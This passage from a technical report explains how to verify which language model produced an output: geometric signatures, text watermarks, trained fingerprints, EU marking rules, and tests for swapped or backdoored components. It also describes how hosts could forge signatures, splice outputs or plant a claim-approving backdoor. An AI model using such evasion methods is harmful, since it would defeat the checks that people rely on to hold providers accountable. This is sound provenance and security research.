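The part in brackets is the hidden state *h*. (A typical final layer has no added constant *b*.) Multiplying by γ and *W* stretches and rotates the sphere, and adding β shifts it. The result is a *d*-dimensional ellipse, strictly called an ellipsoid. It sits inside the much larger space of logits as a comet's flat orbit sits inside three-dimensional space. Every set of logits the model produces lies on the ellipsoid's surface, and the model's *W*, γ and β fix its shape, tilt and position.

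To check an output, the checker runs these steps backwards and measures the length of the result:

*u* = (*W*⁺ℓ − β) / γ, and the output passes if ‖*u*‖ = 1

Here *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*, a matrix that undoes multiplication by *W*, and the division is entry by entry. If the checker has log-probabilities instead of logits, it first subtracts the average from the scores and from each column of *W*. The length of *u* is usually slightly less than 1 because models add a tiny constant during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. This effect shrinks as models get larger.

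The toy model's first two logits are the two coordinates of its hidden state multiplied by 3 and 1, so they are enough to show how the check works without centring or bias. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) produces the logits (1.8, 0.8). The checker divides these by 3 and 1 to recover (0.6, 0.8), and accepts the output because this vector has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1).

Suppose a forger submits (2.0, 0.8). Dividing by the stretches gives about (0.67, 0.8), whose squares add up to about 1.08 rather than 1, so the output fails the ellipse check. Setting the third logit to 1.47 would put the output on the toy model's plane and pass the linear check, but the output would still be off the ellipse. A genuine output from the toy model would also fail on another model's ellipse. For example, if the other model's stretches were 2 and 1, (1.8, 0.8) would map back to (0.9, 0.8), whose squares add up to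 1.45.

A constant temperature doesn't hide the signature. At a temperature of 0.5 the software doubles all the logits, so every output of the toy model maps back to a vector of length 2. A checker who keeps getting exactly 2 can still recognise the ellipse. Quantisation should not matter much either, since developers generally leave the final layer at full precision. Truncation does more harm, because if the endpoint reports fewer than *d* tokens, the checker sees only a shadow of the ellipse. A point outside the shadow must have come from another model, but a point inside it is only weak evidence that this model produced it.

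The researchers tested the ellipse on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. These models have different vocabularies and subspaces, which would have made them easy to tell apart without the ellipse. To prevent this, the researchers kept only the tokens that all the models share and moved each model's outputs into the others' subspaces, which amounts to forging the linear signature. The true source still came closest to length 1 every time, by several orders of magnitude. The ellipse also cleanly separated the final version of Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

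That is far more decisive than any fingerprint in a model's text. But the researchers knew every ellipse in advance because they had the weights of these models. For a closed model, a checker outside the company would have to recover the ellipse from the outputs.

### The cost of recovering an ellipse

It takes five points to determine an ellipse in two dimensions, and *d*(*d* + 3)/2 points in *d* dimensions. Determining the ellipse for Pythia-70m would therefore take 131,840 outputs. For Llama 3 8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, it would take about 8.4 million, whereas 4,096 outputs would be enough to find the model's linear signature.

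*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* estimates the cost of collecting the outputs, using OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Entries in hidden state | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at GPT-4-turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

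A price cut could lower these figures, so computing time is the more lasting obstacle. The time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of *d*, so doubling the size of the hidden state multiplies the time by 64. The researchers timed their program on ellipses of 8 to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used. They warn that such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide. Recovery is possible for small models, and the researchers recovered the ellipse almost exactly for one with a hidden state of 64 entries.

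A provider can make recovery harder still by adding random noise to the scores. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tried this on a toy model whose hidden state also had 64 entries. The attack recovered the correct number of dimensions at every noise level, but the error in the recovered final layer grew in proportion to the noise. Noise therefore protects the ellipse better than it hides the number of dimensions, though it would also make the check less accurate for anyone who knows the ellipse legitimately.

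Because checking scores against the ellipse is easy and recovering the ellipse is so hard, the ellipse could work like the secret key in a message authentication code. The sender and recipient of a message share this key, which the sender uses to compute a tag for the message and the recipient uses to check the tag. The law could require providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. Then, if a customer sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the scores that came with the reply against the provider's ellipse.

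The ellipse authenticates only one set of scores at a time, so someone could save many genuine sets and string them together into a text that the model never wrote. The researchers suggest two defences. The provider could keep a record of everything the model has produced, but this may be too expensive. Alternatively, the third party could use software to reconstruct the earlier text from the log-probabilities, which often carry enough information to do so. A spliced text would not match the reconstruction.

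Another problem is that anyone who can check the ellipse can also forge it. If the assessor is supposed to be an open model such as Llama, the insurer can download the final layer and check the scores. But a dishonest host can download it too, move a cheaper model's scores into Llama's subspace, rescale them to land on the ellipse and pass the check. The check would therefore catch only hosts that don't forge the signature. With a closed model, a reseller serving a substitute would have no practical way to forge the ellipse, but the insurer could not check it without help from the developer or a third party.

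### Orders that a model can't produce

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature that uses only the *ranking*, the order of the tokens from most to least likely, and not the values of their scores.

A model with three tokens and a single number *h* as its hidden state shows why rankings carry a signature. If tokens A, B and C receive the logits 3*h*, 2*h* and *h*, their order is A, B, C when *h* is positive and C, B, A when *h* is negative. The other four orders can't occur, so B can never come first.

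A ranking is *feasible* for a model if some hidden state would produce it. The share of feasible rankings falls very quickly as the vocabulary grows relative to the hidden state. With seven tokens and three entries in the hidden state, there are 5,040 possible rankings, and a random final layer can produce 352 of them, or 7%. With 32,000 tokens and 400 entries, a random final layer can produce about 10²⁶⁰⁸ out of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹. Two models with different final layers are therefore extremely unlikely to share a full ranking by chance. Trained layers aren't random, so this argument is suggestive and needs experimental support.

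To test a ranking, the checker looks for a hidden state that would produce it. The ranking B, A, C, for example, would require 2*h* > 3*h* and 3*h* > *h*. The first is true only if *h* is negative and the second only if it is positive, so the ranking is infeasible. For a real model, the checker writes one such inequality for each pair of neighbours in the ranking and uses linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. If the checker has only the top *k* tokens, the inequalities require those tokens to be in the right order and to score higher than all other tokens.

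A ranking of the *k* most likely tokens can identify a model only if *k* is large enough. Almost any token can come first, so the single most likely token reveals little about the model. As *k* grows, the ranking eventually becomes infeasible for every model except the one that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings from a late checkpoint of a Pythia-70m model and searched for the smallest *k* at which each became infeasible for other models. For a random final layer, this happened before *k* reached 100. For a Pythia model of the same size trained on slightly different data, half the rankings were infeasible by *k* = 370.

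The full rankings completely separated even nearly identical models, though this took longer. The researchers trained the checkpoint on one more document, a single update that changed no weight by more than 0.000122. None of the 100 full rankings was feasible for the updated model. Lowering the precision of the weights also changed the signature completely. A host that changed the final layer even slightly would therefore fail the test. The test would again miss changes confined to earlier layers, because the set of feasible rankings depends only on *W*.

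There is little evidence on larger models. The researchers tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against Olmo 3 8B Instruct, a version with further training, and the ranking became infeasible at *k* = 2,481. Each test took two to three minutes, and the whole search took about half an hour. The result suggests that telling related models of this size apart may take thousands of tokens, but one ranking from one pair of models can't show how much *k* varies.

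### What the hardness proof covers

The word "unforgeable" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about reconstructing the final layer. Suppose an attacker has a set of rankings from a hidden model and wants to construct a matrix the same size as the model's final layer for which all those rankings are feasible. Finlayson and colleagues prove that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class called ∃ℝ, which includes all of NP. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even if the attacker has every ranking the model can produce.

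The proof uses models whose hidden state has only two entries. Each token is then a point on a plane, and a hidden state is a direction that ranks the points by how far along it they lie. As the direction turns through half a circle, the order of the tokens changes by one swap of neighbours at a time until it is completely reversed. Some lists of orders obey this rule but don't correspond to any arrangement of points, and the smallest such list has five tokens. Mathematicians had already shown that deciding whether a suitable arrangement exists is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ. A fast method for building a matrix from its rankings would also settle that question quickly, so building the matrix must be at least as hard.

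The theorem shows that no method can be fast on every set of rankings unless all problems in ∃ℝ can be solved quickly. This is a worst-case result, so the final layers that training produces could still be easy to reconstruct. The average difficulty of ∃ℝ problems is also unknown. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that their result falls short of cryptographic security.

The theorem also doesn't cover someone who wants to fake a single output. That person needs only one new ranking that passes the test, and might find it without reconstructing the matrix. Finlayson and colleagues describe forging single outputs as an open question for both rankings and the ellipse. For the ellipse, the known costs are those of recovering its parameters, and the only argument that a single output is hard to fake is that nobody has found a shortcut.

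A small experiment supports the idea that reconstruction is hard in practice. The researchers created a random final layer with 128 tokens and 64 entries in the hidden state, then used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to fit another layer to its rankings. This generally failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts, but none of the 2,000 further rankings tested on each successful copy was feasible. The researchers tried only this method of attack.

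An attacker can get an approximate copy more easily than an exact one. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together in the rankings, their rows in the final layer are probably similar. Finlayson and colleagues use these correlations to estimate the layer and the size of the hidden state. Their best estimate for Pythia-70m was much too coarse to forge the signature. The model's real rankings became infeasible under the estimate at a *k* of 360 to 390, so the estimate was a poorer match than the model's next checkpoint.

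### Testing allegedly leaked weights

The ranking signature is well suited to checking a claim that a published file contains the weights of a closed model. The checker collects a few rankings from the provider's endpoint and tests whether the final layer in the file could produce them.

If the model's rankings are all feasible, and long enough to rule out other models, Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the leaker must have had access to the real weights. The hardness theorem is relevant here because a fraudster would have to construct a matrix that fits those rankings. But the experiment with 48 rankings suggests that a fraudster may be able to fit a layer to a few rankings collected in advance, so the checker should use prompts the fraudster could not have predicted. Even a convincing match authenticates only the final layer, and the rest of the file could still be worthless.

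If the rankings are infeasible, the file doesn't contain the exact final layer behind the endpoint, but it could still be a real leak. The provider may have updated the model since the leak, or the leaker may have stored the weights at lower precision, and either would change the signature completely. In the Pythia experiments, only the model that had received one extra update stayed feasible beyond *k* = 512, the size of its hidden state. If the leaked file's rankings became infeasible only at a similarly high *k*, that would suggest an almost identical version of the real model, while infeasibility below *k* = 100 would suggest an unrelated one.

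### Who can get the scores

All these tests depend on what the endpoint returns, and access to output scores has become rarer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user reports that log-probabilities have been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, last active in March 2026, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Older models without reasoning can still return log-probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most likely tokens works with GPT-4.1 nano. These are customers' reports, and OpenAI may have changed its rules since.

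Jiri_Podivin reports in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface also rejected such a request for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model is old, and the exchange doesn't show whether Google's own interface accepts them.

Twenty tokens are too few for any of these signatures. A modern model's hidden state has far more than twenty entries, so the checker sees only a projection of the ellipse, and the ranking tests on Pythia and Olmo needed hundreds or thousands of tokens. If an endpoint lets customers ban tokens, the checker can recover the ranking one token at a time by sending the same prompt repeatedly and banning the top token after each request. A ranking as long as the one that separated the two Olmo models would take about 2,500 requests.

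Providers have a reason to withhold scores because full log-probabilities reveal the subspace of the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues propose that providers instead return a ranking of only *k* tokens, without the scores. For Pythia-70m, any *k* between about 370 and 16,000 would reveal the signature, while an attacker's copy of the final layer would be less accurate than the final layer of a similar model. The researchers suggest setting *k* to the size of the hidden state as a cautious choice. For a model like Olmo 3 8B, that would mean returning a ranking of 4,096 tokens.

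## Watermarks and secret responses added by the model's owner

Few endpoints return the output scores that geometric signatures need, and a model's habits of wording change with its instructions and harness. An owner who wants its model to be recognisable can add a mark, either by putting a watermark into the generated text or by training a secret-response mark into the model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that testing for a watermark is meant to show whether AI produced a given text, while testing for a secret-response mark is meant to show whether a given model derives from the tester's own.

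### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method on which much later work builds. It leaves the weights alone and changes how the serving software picks each token:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A setting called γ fixes the green share, for example one half.
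3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws a token as usual.

The split changes at every step, so no word is favoured throughout a text. But the split depends only on the key and the previous token, so anyone with the key can reconstruct it.

In the toy vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, suppose that only the second token is green and δ is 2. The logits become 2, 3 and 0, and the second token's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.71. If the logits had been 10, 1 and 0, the first token would have kept a probability of about 99.9% despite being red. The bias therefore mainly affects the choice of token when the model has several good options. An earlier, stricter version banned red tokens, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

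To test a text, the checker reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as their share of the vocabulary. If *G* of the text's *T* tokens are green, the z-score gives the excess in standard deviations:

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and 130 of the 200 tokens in the insurer's letter are green. Unmarked text would average about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so the letter's z-score is 30/7.07 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000, so the letter counts as watermarked. With the same 65% of green tokens, the score would rise with length, from 3 for a text of 100 tokens to 6 for one of 400.

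Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using a γ of one half and a δ of 2. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold. All those that failed were in the quarter of texts where the model had the least choice of words, typically because it was repeating memorised text. A watermark in the insurer's letter could be hard to detect for the same reason, since much of the letter repeats policy wording. A figure such as 4,100 is only a few tokens long, so no test could find a watermark in the figure alone.

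The false-match rate of 3 in 100,000 also depends on the tokens being independent draws. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it will be green every time, and a human article that repeats the name could pass as watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

### Watermarks that keep the average probabilities

Adding δ makes unlikely tokens more common, even when averaged over all possible green lists. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one of them, picked at random, is green. With a δ of 2, the rarer token's probability becomes 0.45 when it is green and about 0.015 when it is red. The average is 0.23, more than twice its original 0.1.

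An *unbiased* watermark avoids this. For instance, a keyed coin flip could raise the rarer token's probability to 0.2 on heads and lower it to 0 on tails, for an average of 0.1. The checker can recompute the flips and see whether the text follows them. *BiMark* (2025) presents an unbiased variant of the green-list method that uses coin flips to choose the lists.

Other schemes keep the model's probabilities as they are and replace only the random draw. Xu and colleagues class these as sampling-based, as opposed to logit-based methods like the green list. One example is Gumbel-max, which *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) includes in its comparisons. The key and the preceding tokens generate a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If *p* is the token's probability, the software picks the token with the largest value of

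*r*^(1/*p*)

If the numbers were truly random, each token would win with exactly its original probability. For example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and numbers of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the scores are about 0.16, 0.40 and 0.0005, so the second token wins. Winning tokens tend to have high values of *r*, so the checker looks for more high values in the text than chance would produce.

The probabilities stay the same only on average over many keys or contexts. With one key and one context, the numbers are fixed, so the software makes the same choice every time. A customer who sent the same prompt repeatedly might notice the lack of variety, unless the software added fresh randomness.

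### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published its sampling-based watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024 and deployed it in the Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The software first draws a set of candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. A keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The software then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher number, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with new numbers each round until one candidate remains, which becomes the next token. The tokens in watermarked text therefore have more 1s than chance would give. Comparing candidates in pairs keeps each token's average probability the same as it would be without the watermark.

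It is less clear how widely the watermark is now used. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Google was developing marking and detection systems with technologies including SynthID. But Google also uses that name for its image and audio watermarks. Infostart's December account of the new European rules, *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), attributes only those two kinds to SynthID. A company's statement that it uses SynthID therefore does not show that a particular text from Gemini carries the text watermark.

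### From "made by AI" to a named model

A positive watermark test shows that someone generated the text with a particular key. If a company uses one key for all its models, the test can identify the company but not the model. If several companies share a key, the test shows only that the text came from AI.

Even when a key is reserved for one model, the watermark comes from the serving software, not the model's weights. The assessor's host could therefore replace the model and keep the watermarking code, and the answers would still pass the watermark check. The key identifies the model only as long as whoever runs the software uses that key with no other model.

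The simplest way to identify which model wrote a text is to give each model its own key and test the text against every key. Testing more keys increases the risk of a false match. At a threshold of 4, an unmarked text has about a 3% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 keys, so a checker with many keys needs a higher threshold.

A *multi-bit* watermark instead uses one key to write a short message into the text. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 models or, in a system like the insurer's, to label each component. In one simple design, the key assigns each position in the text to one of the ten bits, and the value of that bit determines which half of the vocabulary is green there. The checker reads each bit by seeing which half is used more often at that bit's positions.

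Reading a message takes more text than detecting a mark. In a 200-token letter, each of the ten bits gets only 20 tokens. If 65% of tokens fall in the intended half, the checker will misread each bit about 9% of the time and will read all ten correctly in only about 40% of letters. With 1,000 tokens, it would read the whole message correctly about 99% of the time. Designers can add error-correcting codes, but the extra bits also need tokens.

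### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires a mark showing that content is artificial, but the mark doesn't have to identify the model. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, the article's second paragraph requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input.

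The duty applied immediately to systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave older systems until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed. Hamit gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

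The Act does not prescribe a technology. According to ChannelNews' *AI Act*, a voluntary code of practice calls for at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must indicate whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and can carry further information about its origin. But metadata is easily lost when someone converts or republishes a file, and the code requires it only for formats that can hold it. When someone copies a passage out of a chat window, the watermark may be the only mark left. Providers that don't follow the code must show that their own approach meets the legal requirements, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

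So even if the insurer's writer model complies fully, its mark may only confirm that AI wrote the letter, which the insurer already knew.

### Secret prompts and replies

A watermark in the serving software also doesn't help a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the watermark, so the developer needs a mark in the weights themselves.

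If the copyist publishes weights too, the developer could try comparing them with its own. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tested this with Llama 2 7B, using a distance scale where 0 means identical weights. Three unrelated models of the same size and architecture were 115 to 145 away from it, while known derivatives were 0.7 to 189 away, so no single threshold could separate the two groups.

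The paper's alternative is to train the model on secret prompt-and-reply pairs. Most of its experiments use ten prompts. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply is always the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set also contains 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, to stop the model from collapsing into nonsense. Marking Llama 2 13B took less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

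An unrelated model could give some matching replies by accident, so the owner must decide in advance how many matches to require. Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one independently. The chance of exactly *k* matches is

C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of ten. At least one match would occur by chance in 9.6% of tests, and at least two in 0.4%. Three or more would occur about once in 9,000 tests, so requiring three gives strong evidence while allowing for seven failures.

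This calculation is invalid if the matches aren't independent. If all ten prompts share one reply, a model that happens to answer every strange string with that word would match all ten. The calculation also assumes that the owner fixed the pairs beforehand rather than choosing them to fit the suspect. In practice, an odd reply to a random string is probably far less likely than 1%. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* tested this method with eight prompts and counted a single match as a positive result.

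### How many pairs a model can hold

Strange prompts make accidental matches unlikely, but a host can easily recognise and block them. An owner may also have to reveal a pair as proof, and other hosts can then filter it out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a way to give a model thousands of pairs with ordinary-looking prompts.

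When the prompts are natural questions and the replies are random tokens, the model has to learn answers it would almost never give, and its general performance drops noticeably beyond 256 prompt-reply pairs. Nasery and colleagues instead chose unusual but sensible replies, such as "Deutsch" instead of "German" for the official language of Germany.

To find such replies automatically, the method ranks the model's possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the total, and picks at random from the next three. During training, it also mixes in text from the original model and keeps pulling the weights back towards their original values.

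In this way they added 24,576 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop on a standard set of benchmarks. With 1,024 pairs, the model scored 61.1 on these benchmarks, compared with 55.8 when the replies were random. Leaving out the measures that protect performance raised the share of pairs that survived further training from 77% to 97%, but lowered the score to 58.0.

Sensible replies are easier to match by accident. Since the owner secretly picks one of three tokens, an unrelated model could match up to a third of the time. Nasery and colleagues show that if the owner has *M* pairs, picks each reply from *k* tokens and requires more than *m* matches, the chance of a false match is at most

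exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With 1,024 pairs and three tokens, chance would produce at most about 341 matches on average. If the owner requires more than 512 matches, the formula gives a false-match rate below 1 in 10²⁴, even though the test still works when almost half the pairs are lost.

A large supply of secret prompt-response pairs also lets the owner mark each customer's copy differently. Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to a random selection of copies. When a suspect model gives a secret response, every copy with that pair gains a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. This can reveal which customer passed on the weights, whereas an ordinary secret-response mark would show only who owns the model.

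### A watermark trained into one kind of answer

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* combines watermarks and secret responses by training a model to add a green-list watermark itself when it answers prompts in a whole domain, such as French. The training uses two copies of the model. One stays unchanged, and the other learns to imitate the first copy's probabilities, with the green-list bias added on French text and without it on everything else. Because the mark is then in the weights, it keeps working when someone else runs the model.

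The owner sends the suspect endpoint 1,000 French prompts, joins the replies of up to 200 tokens each, and calculates one z-score for the combined text. This much text makes even a very weak bias detectable. If half the vocabulary is green and 51% of the tokens are green, a 200-token reply would score 0.28, which could easily be chance, but 200,000 tokens would score 8.9. The developers estimate that the queries would cost about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

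The developers tested the method on three open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The largest change in average benchmark score was from 0.63 to 0.62. Scores in French fell slightly more, by 0.01 to 0.03, and the smallest model's score on a programming test fell from 0.37 to 0.31, which the developers attribute to the fragility of small models. The perfect detection rates come from only five trials per condition, but the z-score gives a statistical basis for the result that doesn't depend on those trials.

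The French prompts also look like ordinary queries. When the developers asked GPT-5-mini to pick out the test queries, it caught the random strings used in instructional fingerprinting but missed the French prompts and scalable fingerprinting's natural questions. A host that knew the domain could refuse all French prompts, but it would lose its French-speaking customers.

### What each mark requires

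All these marks need the owner's cooperation, but they differ in what the checker must have afterwards:

| Mark | What it identifies | Evidence needed | Must the checker query the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list or sampling-based watermark | Text generated with a particular key | A text, often of about 200 tokens, more if the wording is predictable | No |
| Secret-response mark | A model and its derivatives | Replies to secret prompts, from about ten to thousands | Yes |
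| Semantically conditioned watermark | A model and its derivatives | About 1,000 replies in the chosen domain | Yes, in the tests so far |

For the insurer's letter, only a watermark is useful, and the insurer would need the key or a detection service from the company that holds it. The agent in the logs is even harder to identify, because its requests are likely to be short and in a fixed format, which leaves little room for a watermark, and the insurer can't freely query a model that somebody else controls.

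The assessor is the best case for a secret-response mark, because its developer can send prompts to the host's endpoint like any other customer. The developer could run the check itself or share some of the pairs with the insurer. But each check shows the host a few more of the secret prompts, which it may learn to recognise. A developer with only ten pairs would soon run out, but 24,576 would be enough to use ten new pairs a day for more than six years.

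## Detecting that a component has been swapped or altered

A secret-response mark can survive retraining, so the insurer can't use it to check whether the assessor still behaves as it did when the insurer approved it. To check that, the insurer has to compare the component's behaviour with a *reference*, a record of how the right version behaves.

Reference answers can come from a trusted copy of the weights, from the developer's own endpoint, or from the suspect endpoint at an earlier date. An earlier record can only be used to detect changes made after that date. If the host was already serving a cheaper model when the insurer signed the contract, today's answers will match the old ones.

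A component can stop matching its reference for several reasons. In a *substitution*, the host serves a different model under the same name. In a *malicious alteration*, someone changes the model to make it misbehave, for example by planting a backdoor that approves any claim containing a certain phrase. A *silent update* is an ordinary change, such as new weights or lower precision, that the host makes without telling its customers. A *serving fault* is an error in the software or hardware that runs an unchanged model. The insurer would respond differently to each, but most tests detect a difference without identifying its cause.

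### Checking the files

Detection is easiest when the insurer holds the component's files. A hash function turns a file into a short value that changes if anyone alters even one bit, so the insurer can compare it with the value the developer published. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a standard for photos and videos to this use. The developer lists the hash and location of each model file in a *manifest*, a record it signs cryptographically. The manifest of a fine-tuned model also lists the base model and the new training data as ingredients.

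A changed configuration can alter the assessor's behaviour as much as changed weights can, so hashing the weights alone is not enough. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose a component inventory that links signed hashes of the weights, the configuration and the software that runs the model. They argue that two existing inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can list these parts but don't cryptographically tie them together. They compare the formats' features and don't measure how many attacks each would catch. A component with a valid signed hash can still be unsafe, because a developer can sign a model that already has a backdoor.

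These records are less developed for systems that combine several models. C2PA doesn't yet give guidance on how to represent an ensemble, in which several models produce an output together. Prakash (2026) notes in *LDP* that two common protocols for connecting agents, Google's A2A and Anthropic's MCP, don't expose the identity of the model behind an agent. The paper proposes an identity card with fields for the model's name, its version and a fingerprint of its weights, but a dishonest operator could copy the right values onto the card.

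If nobody has published a trusted hash, the insurer can still check what kind of model a file contains. *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025) does this using the model's *computation graph*, which records the operations the model performs and how data flows between them. The software groups each unbranched sequence of operations into a block, then searches for arrangements of blocks typical of a model family. For example, ResNet image-recognition models repeat a recognisable pattern from layer to layer.

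The software correctly identified 96.4% of the 1,483 models in a public collection. Some of the collection's original labels were too broad, so Schulz and Evans replaced them with more specific ones based on the file names, which greatly improved the results. The method can reveal that a file contains the wrong kind of model, but it would not detect a fine-tuned or backdoored copy with the same graph, because it reads the operations and not the weights.

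### Recomputing the answers

Even if the model file is correct, the host's server may be running a different model. If the insurer has the genuine weights, it can check by sending the host a prompt, running the same prompt on its own copy and comparing the answers. Setting the temperature near zero removes most of the randomness from sampling, but small numerical differences remain.

These differences arise because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. Suppose a computer rounds to whole numbers after every step. Adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The order of additions inside a model can change when it runs on a different processor or when a different number of requests are handled together in a *batch*. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one ranks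 higher.

Bruckner saw this variation even in one-word answers. At a temperature of zero, 90.4% of his sets of repeated answers were identical when they came from the same provider, compared with 84.5% when he pooled answers across providers. Longer texts are less likely to match. If numerical noise changed one token in a thousand, a reply of 1,000 tokens would match exactly only 37% of the time, and a single changed token can alter the rest of the text.

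The insurer can avoid that problem by running the host's reply through its own copy of the model instead of generating a second text. At each position, it checks how highly the copy ranks the token that the host returned. A genuine reply should consist mostly of highly ranked tokens, and a small numerical difference at one position doesn't disrupt the comparison at the next.

Because sampling sometimes picks unlikely tokens, the insurer needs to know how much variation is normal. One method for this is the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparisons. RUT scores each reply based on its tokens' ranks in the reference model's predictions. The checker then sorts the host's reply by score among the reference model's own replies. If the host runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land in any position. Among 99 reference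 replies, for instance, it should land in the first ten positions about one time in ten. If the host's replies keep landing near one end, the host's setup differs in some way from the reference model's.

Wang and colleagues tried RUT on 36 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It told all 630 pairs of different models apart, but it also falsely reported a difference when two of the 36 models were each compared with themselves.

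### Inputs close to a decision boundary

Customers often can't get the weights, so much of the research assumes that they can only send queries. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) studies this problem for image classifiers, which assign one label to each image. A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by *decision boundaries*. Altering the weights moves these boundaries slightly, so an image close to a boundary may get a new label, while an image far from any boundary keeps its label.

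The owner therefore collects images near the boundaries and records their labels before deploying the model. One way to find such images is to distort ordinary ones just enough to change their labels. The owner later sends the collected images to the deployed model, and any changed label is evidence of tampering. If each image has a probability *p* of changing its label and the images react independently, the chance that at least one of *s* images reveals the tampering is

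1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

With a *p* of 0.5, seven images are enough for a 99% chance of detection. With a *p* of 0.01, it takes 459.

Specially chosen test images reveal tampering much more often than ordinary ones. When Le Merrer and Trédan planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, it changed its labels for about 5% of ordinary images and 46% of images made of random black and white pixels. At those rates, ten ordinary images would catch the backdoor 42% of the time and ten random ones 99.8% of the time. Random images work well because training does little to determine the boundaries between labels in regions far from any real digit.

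A classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so this test has no false alarms. But a language model's answers vary, and a checker has to allow for that. The ESF method, described earlier, records every token the untouched model could plausibly produce at a given position. Other methods compare many answers statistically.

Some alterations are undetectable in practice. Le Merrer and Trédan compressed one classifier by setting its smallest weights to zero. At the lightest settings, this changed the weights but not the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images, and the researchers found no image that revealed the change.

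### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a *two-sample test*. The checker sends the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

Their method, MET for short, measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

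score = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The score should be close to zero if both samples have the same source. It rises when replies resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample. (The statistical name for this distance is the maximum mean discrepancy.)

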